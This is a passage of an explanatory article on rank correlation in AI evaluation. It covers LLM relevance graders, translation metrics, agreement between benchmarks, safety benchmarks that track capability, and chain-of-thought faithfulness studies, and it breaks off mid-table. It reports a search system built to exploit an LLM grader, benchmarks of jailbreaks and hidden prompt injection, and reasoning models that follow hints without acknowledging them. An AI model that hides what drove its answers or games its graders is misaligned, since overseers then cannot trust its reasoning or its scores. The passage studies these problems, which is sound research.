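| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.894 | 0.108 | 0.870 | 0.115 | 0.931 | 0.187 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.862 | 0.050 | 0.717 | 0.036 | 0.868 | 0.062 |

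FLAN-T5-large, a small model with under a billion parameters, had a κ 80% lower than GPT-4o's in 2023, but its τ was only 5% lower. When Farzi and Dietz merged the four grades into relevant and not relevant, its κ was between 0.21 and 0.29, so it wasn't grading at random. Averaging a weak signal over thousands of passages is usually enough to separate good search systems from bad ones.

Farzi and Dietz conclude that small models may be enough for ranking systems, but that individual labels, such as those used to train a new system, require a large model. Even a τ of 0.9 is weak evidence that a model labels passages as a person would, because one model in the table reached a τ of 0.87 with a κ of only 0.06.

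The scoring measure matters for LLM graders too. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian legal documents, finds LLM judgments usable for comparing systems by nDCG or reciprocal rank, but inadequate for comparing them by the share of relevant documents in the top ten.

### Does a high τ justify replacing human assessors?

Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's judgments "can replace fully manual judgments" for ranking systems. They also found no clear benefit from having people filter or correct the LLM's labels. Clarke and Dietz reanalysed the data and disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024). They point out that an earlier experiment with GPT-3.5 had already reached a τ of 0.86, and that the researchers who ran it still argued against abandoning human judgment. Those researchers' main concern, stated in *Perspectives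 on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), was that "LLMs are not people".

Clarke and Dietz first looked at the 20 best systems, where τ was 0.51, compared with 0.89 over all the systems. Human and LLM judgments therefore disagreed on the order of about a quarter of the pairs in the top 20. The system ranked first under UMBRELA was fifth under the human assessors, and the assessors' top system was sixth under UMBRELA.

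This is a good reason not to use UMBRELA to declare a winner, but it doesn't show that a second person would have done better. The best systems have similar scores, so any two graders would agree less on their order than on the order of the whole list. Separating the two effects would require τ among the same 20 systems under two sets of human judgments. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that they have no second set, which they lacked the time and money to collect.

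The stronger evidence comes from a system that Clarke's team built to exploit the grader. It collected passages from 15 preliminary searches, used GPT-4o to grade them, and put the highest-graded ones first. It ranked fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under the assessors. Random error would rarely move a system that far, and averaging over more topics wouldn't close the gap, because the grader favours this system on every topic.

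Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did something similar. They reordered each system's results by UMBRELA's labels and ranked the systems again under both graders. Among the top 60 systems τ fell to 0.63, and among the top five it was −0.40. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA but only 0.68 to 0.72 under human assessors. The reordering also improved the systems' scores under human judgment, so honest developers have a good reason to adopt it. A high τ measured before they adopt it is weak evidence that τ will be high afterwards.

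Soboroff, who co-wrote the UMBRELA study, argues more generally that judging whether a document is relevant is the same task as searching for relevant documents, so an LLM that writes the answer key is in effect another search system. No system can score higher than the answer key. If a new system finds a relevant document that the LLM did not mark as relevant, the system gets no credit for it. When people make the judgments, the limit is human performance, which Soboroff considers the proper goal.

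In a 2001 experiment, Soboroff and two colleagues marked documents from TREC pools as relevant at random and found that the best systems then looked like the worst. Random selection favours documents that many systems find, so it penalises both the best systems, which find relevant documents that others miss, and the worst, which return irrelevant documents that others don't.

Soboroff's argument is weaker when the grader knows more than the systems, for example because it has seen judgments on the same topics. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* adds that a grader might be too expensive to run as a search engine. Cost matters less as models become cheaper, and it doesn't prevent a team from using the grader only to reorder a few top results, as Clarke's team did.

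Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested whether LLM graders favour LLM-based search systems. They compared a traditional keyword search, seven LLM-based systems and six artificial "oracles". An oracle puts the results in the best order according to the human labels, and most of the oracles then swap a few good results with bad ones. Balog and colleagues' scores for the 2019 topics, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the grader, give these values of τ between human and LLM rankings:

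| Systems compared | Number | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search and LLM-based systems | 8 | 0.86 |
| Oracles | 6 | 0.60 |
| All together | 14 | 0.08 |

The LLM grader orders each group fairly well, but it reverses 37 of the 48 pairs of an oracle and another system. It places every LLM-based system above every oracle, whereas the order based on human labels is usually the opposite. Its κ on relevant versus not relevant is 0.46, close to the 0.50 that Farzi and Dietz list for GPT-4o on the same year's topics. Two graders with similar label agreement can therefore have τ values as different as 0.08 and 0.89, depending on which systems they rank.

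Balog and colleagues call this a clear bias towards LLM-based systems. Part of it probably comes from the design, because they used the same human labels to build the oracles and to score them. A second human assessor would also have marked the oracles down. On the same 2019 topics, Parry and colleagues scored their new annotators as if they were search systems and estimated a practical upper limit of about 0.81 for nDCG@10, well below the ideal of 1. But a second assessor's disagreement wouldn't explain why LLM-based systems rose from about 0.7 under human labels to about 0.9 under Gemini's.

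The organisers of the TREC evaluation have continued to use LLM graders alongside people. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) combined the labels of several LLMs and call the result a reliable substitute for human judgment for ranking whole systems. In their published nDCG@30 scores for 46 systems on 22 topics, τ between the human and LLM rankings is 0.92, but it falls to 0.81 among the 20 best systems and 0.51 among the ten best. The same two systems place first and second in both rankings.

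Agreement near the top of the ranking is better here than Clarke and Dietz found a year earlier, although the two sets of systems differ. The low value for the ten best systems is hard to interpret because their human scores span only 0.07. Label agreement remained low. In a separate task, teams submitted their own automatic labels, and the best submissions matched the assessors on only 30 to 34% of labels.

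The 2025 results address the worry about accuracy better than the worry about circularity. They show that LLM graders can rank a varied set of existing systems about as well as a second person might, but not what happens once developers optimise for the grader. Balog and colleagues recommend using LLMs to make better use of assessors' time instead of replacing them. This seems the safer policy, because human judgments on even a few dozen topics would reveal a system like the one that fell from fifth place to 28th.

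### Machine translation: from correlation to pairwise accuracy

Machine translation researchers face the same question. Human ratings of translations are slow and expensive to collect, so developers use automatic metrics, which are programs that score a translation, often by comparing it with a professional's. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly metrics task in which human raters and metrics score the same translations. For years the organizers judged each metric mainly by Pearson's r between its scores for the translation systems and the human scores, computed separately for each language pair, such as English to German.

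A single very poor system can push Pearson's r close to 1 however the metric orders the good ones, and some WMT language pairs had such outliers. Many language pairs also had only about ten systems, too few to distinguish most good metrics by r.

In the early 2020s the task adopted pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric and the human raters put in the same order. Within one language pair and without ties, this is Kendall's τ rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5 instead of 0. An outlier has limited influence. Among ten systems, for example, it appears in only nine of the 45 pairs.

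The main advantage of counting correctly ordered system pairs is that the counts can be added across language pairs, even though the scores can't be compared. Suppose a metric orders 36 of 45 system pairs correctly for one language pair, 20 of 28 for a second and 60 of 66 for a third. Its overall accuracy is 116/139, or 0.83. This figure gives more weight to language pairs with more systems. It also looks more precise than it is, since the 139 system pairs come from only 30 systems.

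Ties matter most when researchers compare translations of a single sentence. Human raters often give two translations the same score, for example because neither contains an error. *Ties Matter* (2023) shows that the usual versions of τ give a metric no credit for predicting such a tie. In its example, one metric gets one of 15 pairs wrong and another gets six wrong, but the existing versions of τ give the two about the same score or give the worse one a higher score. A metric could also gain by rounding its scores, because if it gives every translation of a sentence the same score, τ is undefined and the sentence drops out of the average.

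The proposed remedy counts a tie as a third possible verdict:

accuracy = (C + T_both) / (all pairs)

C is the number of pairs that the metric and the raters order the same way, and T_both is the number that both score as ties. In the example, the two metrics score 14/15 and 9/15. Most modern metrics produce decimal scores that almost never tie exactly, so a second step, tie calibration, finds the threshold below which a difference in the metric's scores counts as a tie.

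In its 2024 round, the WMT metrics task used this tie-calibrated accuracy for single sentences and a new measure, soft pairwise accuracy, for whole systems. Ordinary pairwise accuracy treats a narrow lead like a clear one. The soft version instead compares how confident the raters and the metric are about each pair. A permutation test on the human scores gives a one-sided p-value for the claim that system A is better than system B, and the same test on the metric's scores gives another. The pair then contributes

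1 − |p_human − p_metric|

and the result is the average over all pairs. Suppose the raters slightly prefer A (p = 0.45) and the metric slightly prefers B (p = 0.55). The pair would count as an error in ordinary pairwise accuracy, but here it contributes 0.90. If the raters clearly prefer A (p = 0.01) and the metric clearly prefers B (p = 0.99), it contributes only 0.02. A metric also loses credit for false certainty: if it clearly prefers A (p = 0.01) while the raters see no difference (p = 0.50), the pair contributes 0.51.

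## Same models, different benchmarks

Rankings from two benchmarks can differ for more reasons than rankings from two graders marking the same answers. The benchmarks usually share only the models, since the questions, the answer format, the grader and often the skill tested all change. Researchers still compute Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ between the two rankings, mostly to support a claim about one of the benchmarks.

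### Agreement as evidence of validity

To show that a new benchmark measures something real, many developers rank the same models on it and on a well-known benchmark, then report a high correlation between the two rankings. *League of LLMs* (2025), a method in which language models evaluate each other, reports a ρ of 0.93 with LiveCodeBench and 0.81 with HumanEval, two programming benchmarks, and 0.71 to 0.74 with three established mathematics rankings. The paper cites these values as evidence that its own rankings are reliable. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) compares its new benchmark with Chatbot Arena, a site where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The highest ρ is 0.70, and the paper concludes that the benchmark captures the models' real capabilities.

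If two tests measure the same ability well, they should rank people, or models, in a similar order. Psychologists call this kind of evidence convergent validity. But a similar order doesn't prove that the tests measure the same ability.

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, call the practice benchmark agreement testing. They point out that researchers also use a low correlation as evidence that a new benchmark covers something the old ones miss. Because either result can count as a success, the test means little unless researchers say in advance which one they expect.

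Some papers check more than rank correlation. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which tests whether language models can build efficient benchmarks, reports ρ and the share of model pairs in the same order as on a reference benchmark. It also checks whether the agreement extends to held-out models and how closely the new scores match the reference scores.

### How the choice of models changes τ

Perlitz and colleagues collected results up to January 2024 for over 200 models on more than 40 benchmarks. They computed Kendall's τ between pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common, and varied the choices that researchers normally make without comment.

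The choice of models strongly affected τ. MT-Bench uses a language model to grade answers to 80 multi-turn questions and was designed to match human preferences. Its τ with Chatbot Arena ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on which models Perlitz and colleagues included. Across all the benchmarks, the standard deviation of τ between random sets of models approached 0.25 for the smallest sets. Two teams that each picked a handful of models from the same leaderboards could therefore easily report τ values 0.3 apart.

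They also compared random sets of models with sets of neighbours in the ranking, such as the third to the seventh. The sets of neighbours had a lower average τ, as expected for a narrow range, and the difference grew as the sets got smaller. The top three models almost never ranked in the same order on different benchmarks.

The choice of reference benchmark mattered too. In a comparison over 20 random models, Chatbot Arena had these values of τ with six other benchmarks:

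| Benchmark | What it contains | τ with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | multi-turn questions | 0.87 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | instructions to follow | 0.82 |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 0.76 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | difficult reasoning tasks | 0.72 |
| AGIEval | human-level problem solving | 0.66 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | average of six benchmarks | 0.36 |

Comparing a new benchmark only with the Open LLM Leaderboard might have led to the opposite conclusion from comparing it with MT-Bench. The leaderboard's τ with MMLU was 0.81, but part of that agreement is automatic because MMLU is one of the six benchmarks in the leaderboard's average.

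*Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of conversations in European languages, shows how coarse τ becomes with few models. It compares its ranking of five models with their rankings on four other benchmarks and finds a τ of 0.60 with Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), 0.40 with GPQA Diamond, 0.20 with the exam benchmark HLE and 0.00 with BrowseComp, a test of web research. Of the ten pairs of models, eight, seven, six and five respectively are in the same order, so a difference of only three pairs separates fairly good agreement from none. The paper sensibly calls the values descriptive rather than significant.

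### Pearson's r, ρ and τ on different scales

Researchers often call agreement high when the coefficient passes a fixed threshold, but the thresholds vary. Perlitz and colleagues cite one study that required 0.8 for both rank and score correlations, and another that required 0.7 for rank correlation alone. When they plotted Pearson's r against τ for all their pairs of benchmarks, the points followed a line:

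r = 0.86τ + 0.21

The paper describes this as a difference of about 0.2 between the two coefficients, but on its own line relating them, the gap is close to 0.2 only when agreement is poor. The gap shrinks to 0.14 at τ = 0.5 and 0.11 at τ = 0.7. A threshold of 0.8 is still much stricter for τ than for r, because r reaches 0.8 on that line when τ is only 0.69.

A gap of this kind is normal and doesn't mean that either coefficient is biased. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, the three coefficients are linked by

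r = sin(πτ/2) and ρ = (6/π) arcsin(r/2)

For example, when τ = 0.5, r is 0.71 and ρ is 0.69. Real benchmark scores are rarely normally distributed, so the formulas give only a rough conversion, but they let readers compare a study that reports ρ with one that reports τ.

### Recommendations and a relative threshold

Perlitz and colleagues make four recommendations, and offer a software package, BenchBench, that carries them out:

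- Compare a new benchmark with an aggregate of all suitable benchmarks instead of one. The aggregate ranks each model by its win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that it wins.
- Use at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range of quality.
- Report agreement separately for sets of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models, so that readers can see whether it holds for close competitors.
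- Judge the correlation against those of other benchmarks instead of a fixed threshold.

The result originally had a standard deviation of 0.31 across different choices of reference, model set and correlation coefficient. Following the recommendations reduced this to 0.10.

Ten models is a low minimum because the confidence interval is still wide. Sampling from the whole range also makes agreement easier to reach, so a user choosing between two similar models should look at the results for neighbouring models.

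A less obvious problem with aggregating by win rate is that adding an irrelevant model can change the order of the others. Zhang and Hardt (2024) show this in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. In their example, models 1 and 2 of three tie with ten wins each across nine tasks. They then add a fourth model, which loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but to model 1 on only six. This puts model 2 ahead by 19 wins to 16, although the original three models keep the same order on every task. Zhang and Hardt found the same effect in HELM, a large collection of language tasks, where adding the weaker 80% of models changed the order of the top 20%. The aggregate reference therefore depends on which models it includes, and researchers who use it should publish the list of models.

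The relative threshold is the weakest of the four recommendations. BenchBench collects the correlations of many existing benchmarks with the reference, then calculates how many standard deviations the new benchmark's correlation is above or below their mean. It counts the new benchmark as agreeing with the reference if its correlation is no more than one standard deviation below the mean.

A relative threshold has the advantage of allowing for closely matched models, which lower every benchmark's correlation with the reference. But it can't detect when all the benchmarks agree poorly with the reference. Suppose the existing correlations average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A new benchmark with a τ of 0.15 passes, even though it orders barely more than half the pairs the same way as the reference. If the existing correlations instead average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.03,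 a new benchmark with a τ of 0.85 fails. When the correlations are roughly normal, about 84% of benchmarks will pass whatever the average level of agreement.

A single outlier can also change whether other benchmarks pass. The six values in the table above have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.18, so the threshold is about 0.52 and only the Open LLM Leaderboard fails. If we remove the leaderboard, the threshold rises to 0.68, and AGIEval, which passed before with a τ of 0.66, now fails. It is safer to report τ itself next to the noise ceiling for the two benchmarks, with the relative position as extra information. Perlitz and colleagues accept that unreliable benchmarks limit the agreement one can expect, and leave a correction to later work.

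### How well current benchmarks agree

Epoch AI publishes a matrix of Spearman correlations between the benchmarks it tracks. Across 17 benchmarks, with at least five models shared by each pair of benchmarks, the median ρ is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch's notes on its method list 15 benchmarks and swap the last two figures, but Epoch reports in its summary that agreement is higher within categories.) By the rough conversion above, a ρ of 0.73 corresponds to a τ of about 0.54, so two benchmarks typically rank almost a quarter of model pairs in opposite orders.

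Epoch warns that many of these values come from few models, which evaluators did not choose at random, and that the range of release dates also affects the correlations. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its correlations are likely to be lower even if it is just as good.

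In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 openly available models on 15 benchmarks with standardized prompts. For each benchmark, they averaged its τ with the other four in its domain. These averages ranged from 0.52 for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to 0.79 for ARC (science questions) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions). The mean across all 15 was 0.72, equivalent to a ρ of about 0.9, clearly higher than Epoch's 0.79 within categories. The standardized prompts may have helped raise agreement, but so did the models, which ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and often included a small and a large version from the same family.

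Agreement between the three domains varied more. Calculated from Qian and colleagues' average scores for the 11 models, τ is 0.82 between general reasoning and knowledge, but only 0.49 between mathematics and general reasoning and 0.45 between mathematics and knowledge. The largest Llama model ranks second in general reasoning and seventh in mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1 ranks ninth in general reasoning and fifth in mathematics.

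Qian and colleagues treat a high average τ as a sign of a good benchmark, calling values above 0.7 high and values below 0.4 low. This can penalize a benchmark for being short or for measuring something different. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so random error alone will lower its agreement with the others. Qian and colleagues' knowledge group also includes tests of instruction following and emotional intelligence, whose makers would not want them to rank models exactly as a science exam does.

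### Training every model before the test

Results for the two DeepSeek and Llama models suggest one reason why benchmarks rank models differently. Developers train their models on different material, some of which resembles particular tests. A model trained on questions like those in a benchmark can therefore score higher on it than an equally able model that wasn't.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this idea by giving every model the same practice. They used 61 openly available models from six families, ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Some were base models, which developers train only to predict text, and others had extra training to follow instructions. The 24 benchmarks each had at least 1,000 training examples and covered language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics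 and medicine.

Zhang and colleagues first ran each model, as released, on each benchmark. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of each model for each benchmark, using that benchmark's training examples. They trained each copy for five passes through the examples, at three learning rates, and used a separate set of validation questions to choose which version to keep. This produced 61 × 24 = 1,464 fine-tuned models, each tested on the benchmark it was trained for. They computed τ for each of the 276 pairs of benchmarks before and after fine-tuning.

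| Benchmarks compared | τ as released | τ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All 276 pairs | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Language understanding, among themselves | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Question answering, among themselves | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Language understanding with science | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| NQ-Open with all others | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Two benchmarks ordered 24% of model pairs differently before fine-tuning and 12% after it. In the 2025 preprint, Zhang and colleagues had used fixed training settings instead of three learning rates and found a slightly smaller rise in agreement, from 0.51 to 0.74.

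Model rankings changed the most on NQ-Open, where the model has to write a short answer to a factual question. The paper's chart of these rankings leaves out changes that could be due to chance. As released, Qwen1.5-14B ranks 50th of the 61 models, one place behind a GPT-2 model with about a fortieth of its parameters. After fine-tuning, the Qwen model ranks 14th and the GPT-2 model 57th. The Qwen model can hardly have learned from so little training enough facts to explain this rise, so it more likely learned what kind of answer the benchmark accepts.

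### What the experiment shows about the cause

Fine-tuning might have created the agreement instead of revealing it, for example by making all the models alike. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against this. They ranked the models by how well they predicted text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and arXiv written in 2025, after the models' release. For base models, this ranking before any fine-tuning had an average τ of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, so the models were already close to their final order. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

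The experiment is strong evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks, at least for smaller open models. But τ may also rise partly because fine-tuning makes the rankings less noisy. Before fine-tuning, many of the smallest models probably score close to random guessing on the harder tasks, so their order is mostly noise. Fine-tuning spreads their scores out, which raises τ even if no model had an unfair advantage. Comparing split-half reliability before and after fine-tuning would separate the two effects.

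The final ranking is also largely a ranking by scale. Zhang and colleagues found that it follows training compute, and the largest model has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. Their selection of benchmarks may also have helped, because they dropped six on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example because more than a fifth of the models did not improve.

Giving every model the same training data doesn't guarantee a neutral comparison either. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose a method that needs only one solved example, which the model first trains on to learn the format. The model then answers the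 benchmark's questions many times and is rewarded for giving its own most common answer, so the training doesn't use the benchmark's correct answers.

This method also brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two mathematics benchmarks, closer together. When Wang and Heckel applied it to a 7-billion-parameter base model and to versions that other researchers had trained for reasoning, the original 27-point gap almost disappeared. But the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output kept an advantage, so familiarity with the test doesn't explain every difference between models.

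Removing quirks of the format can also lower agreement. To reduce bias, *ABCD* (2026) changed how models answer multiple-choice questions. The correlation between GPQA and two easier benchmarks rose, but INCLUDE, a multilingual benchmark, agreed less with the English ones. The old format had probably favoured the same models on both INCLUDE and the English ones, which made the benchmarks look more alike than they were.

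The results for small open models may not hold for the leading closed models. Zhang and colleagues couldn't give those models the same training, because some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models. Nobody outside the companies knows how much each model has been trained for a given benchmark. Unequal preparation might explain less of the disagreement between benchmarks over how these models rank if all the leading developers prepare thoroughly for the well-known tests, and more if they prepare for different ones. Newer benchmarks also often have no training examples.

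Zhang and colleagues reply by blaming companies that don't allow fine-tuning. That may be fair, but it doesn't explain why closed models rank differently on different benchmarks. They also say their method measures a model's potential and should complement ordinary testing. Potential matters to a company that plans to adapt an open model to its own work, but the ordinary ranking, including any advantage from practice, matters more to someone who will use a model as released.

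### General ability as a common cause

Even a τ of 0.76 between two benchmarks doesn't show that they measure the same skill. More training, better data and more parameters usually make a model better at law, programming and chemistry together, so tests of those subjects will rank models similarly even though the tests share no questions or skills.

Suppose a law exam and a programming test each have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, and have nothing else in common. The correlation between them will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A partial correlation estimates what remains after adjusting for general ability, g:

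partial r = (r_AB − r_Ag r_Bg) / √((1 − r_Ag²)(1 − r_Bg²))

Here r_AB is the correlation between the two tests, and r_Ag and r_Bg are their correlations with general ability. The partial correlation is 0 if r_AB is 0.81 and 0.21 if r_AB is 0.85. A benchmark maker who reported 0.81 as proof of validity would have shown only that better models tend to score higher on both tests.

Perlitz and colleagues also warn that strong models are strong at many tasks. Psychologists have known of the same pattern in people since 1904, when Spearman found that those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed a single factor of general intelligence to explain it. To measure such a factor, researchers often use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation. This combination, called the first principal component,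 typically explains 40 to 60% of the variance in human tests.

For language models the share is usually higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks with a related method and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies. The average correlation between tests was 0.56 in the first and 0.73 in the second, where a general factor explained about 66% of the variance. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the first component explained 70% before fine-tuning and 86% after.

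These figures depend heavily on which models the researchers include. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for models released between 2019 and 2025. All 28 correlations between eight benchmarks were positive, and for 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. But later models generally score higher on all the benchmarks, so combining early and late models inflates the correlations. When Krakauer split the models by period, the first component of four benchmarks explained 92% of the variance for models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% for those released after September 2024, when developers began to train models specifically for reasoning.

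The drop could mean that models have become more specialized, but we can infer very little from the 64% figure alone because the last period contains only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even with random scores, and usually much more.

A dominant component also need not correspond to a single ability inside the models. Krakauer notes that shared training text or the steady improvement of later models could produce the same pattern. For interpreting a correlation between two benchmarks, the size of the common factor matters more than its source. We should expect a high ρ between almost any two tests over a wide range of models.

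### Safety benchmarks that track capability

The common factor matters most when a benchmark is supposed to measure something other than capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI safety benchmarks mainly measure general capability. If they do, a developer could train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

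They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and computed the first principal component, which explained 71% of the variance. They used each model's value on this component as its capability score. They then calculated Spearman's ρ between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

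| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | ρ with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment of social groups | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resisting prompts that bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
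| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. The safety benchmarks at the top of the table have higher correlations than this, but with a combined capability score. A combined score contains less random error than a single benchmark, so almost any test will have a higher correlation with it. A fairer comparison is with the capability benchmarks' own correlations with the combined score. Because that score explains 71% of their variance, a typical correlation is √0.71, or 0.84. By this standard, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench behave much like ordinary capability benchmarks, but Chatbot Arena clearly less so.

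Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks track capability. They compare this to the jangle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two things differ because they have different names. The choice of metric alone can cause the problem. When they measured how well models' stated confidence matched their accuracy on MMLU, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy and the root mean square calibration error had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a term that shrinks as a model gets more questions right, so a more accurate model can get a better score without being better calibrated.

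A safety property can be important even if its benchmark correlates highly with capability. Models may become more truthful as they become more capable, in which case TruthfulQA scores should rise with capability. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should then spend their time on problems that larger models won't solve. A low correlation also doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test with random scores would have a correlation near zero. They recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability.

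*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar check to benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides whether they were unsafe. From the same answers, the correlation between the models' R-Judge and MMLU scores is 0.71 if the R-Judge score gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 if it counts only how many safe records the model recognizes as safe. The benchmark's official score has another flaw, because a program that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models.

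Wang and colleagues also found that a small sample of models can give a misleading correlation. Among the first seven models, those better at recognizing safe records in R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks (ρ = −0.64). This looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but with 18 models ρ was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a ρ of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what chance produces for two unrelated rankings.

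AgentHarm can give less capable models higher safety scores. Its safety score is 1 minus the share of each harmful task that the agent completes, with no separate term for refusals, so a model that tries a harmful task and fails scores the same as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models on GPQA, has the best AgentHarm score of the 18 but ranks second from last on InjecAgent, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

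Wang and colleagues tested whether the safety benchmarks measured anything beyond capability by computing partial correlations, using MMLU and GPQA scores to adjust for general knowledge. After this adjustment, none of the three safety benchmarks was clearly correlated with success at ordinary customer-service tasks. With about 19 models, however, the test could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.62, so weaker ones may exist. The adjustment is also incomplete, because two knowledge tests don't capture skills such as planning, which can still raise or lower the partial correlation.

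The one relation that survived was between AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, a separate set of forbidden requests that the researchers combined with jailbreak prompts. Their partial correlation was 0.72, with a wide interval of 0.17 to 0.97 when the researchers resampled whole developers. Still, this is better evidence that the two benchmarks measure the same thing than a higher raw correlation would be, because general knowledge can't easily explain it. Both test whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the result supports using them to measure that behaviour, but not safety in general.

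## Same reasoning transcripts, different classifiers: chain-of-thought faithfulness

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can help people supervise a model, but only if it shows what actually led to the answer. To test this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. A classifier, such as a keyword rule or another language model, then judges whether each chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it acknowledges the hint's role in the answer. The model's faithfulness rate is the share of these cases judged faithful.

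Published faithfulness rates for DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, differ widely. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports 39%, while *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports 74.8% with one classifier and 94.8% with another.

We can't calculate whether the two studies rank models alike, because they have only one model in common. Chen and colleagues tested the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, while Young tested 12 openly available models, of which only R1 overlaps. With one model, there are no pairs to compare for Kendall's τ, and the formula for Spearman's ρ divides by zero.

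In *Lie to Me*, a companion study on the same data, Young (2026) gives three likely reasons for the gap between 39% and 74.8%. The hints were more explicit than those Chen and colleagues used, the version of R1 may have changed, and the classifier probably used a broader definition of an admission. We can't separate these effects. But the 20-point difference between 74.8% and 94.8% comes entirely from the classifier, because the transcripts are the same.

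Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, add a fourth figure for R1. The model described the influence of a hint from a Stanford professor 59% of the time, according to a strict judge that didn't count mere repetition of the hint. They also tested a preview version of QwQ-32B, while Young tested the final version. R1 is ahead of QwQ in both studies, but τ can only be 1 or −1 when just two models are ranked.

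### Three classifiers

Young used 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond and five kinds of hint:

- Sycophancy: a Stanford professor believes that this is the answer.
- Consistency: the model itself chose this answer in an earlier conversation.
- Metadata: tags around the question contain an answer key.
- Grader: the automatic grading system expects this answer.
- Unethical: the answer comes from unauthorized access to the answer key.

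The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, between 554 and 1,308 per model. Three classifiers labelled every case. The first, a regex detector, searches the chain of thought for 38 text patterns, such as a phrase about what the professor suggested, and labels the transcript faithful if any pattern matches. The second, the pipeline, keeps those faithful labels and sends the remaining transcripts to three language models, which decide by majority vote. The third is a single language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which judges every transcript. The overall faithfulness rates were 74.4% for the regex detector, 82.6% for the pipeline and 69.7% for Sonnet.

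### Ranking the 12 models

The rates for each model are enough to compute both coefficients for the pipeline and Sonnet. Here d is the pipeline rank minus the Sonnet rank.

| Model | Pipeline | Rank | Sonnet | Rank | d | d² |
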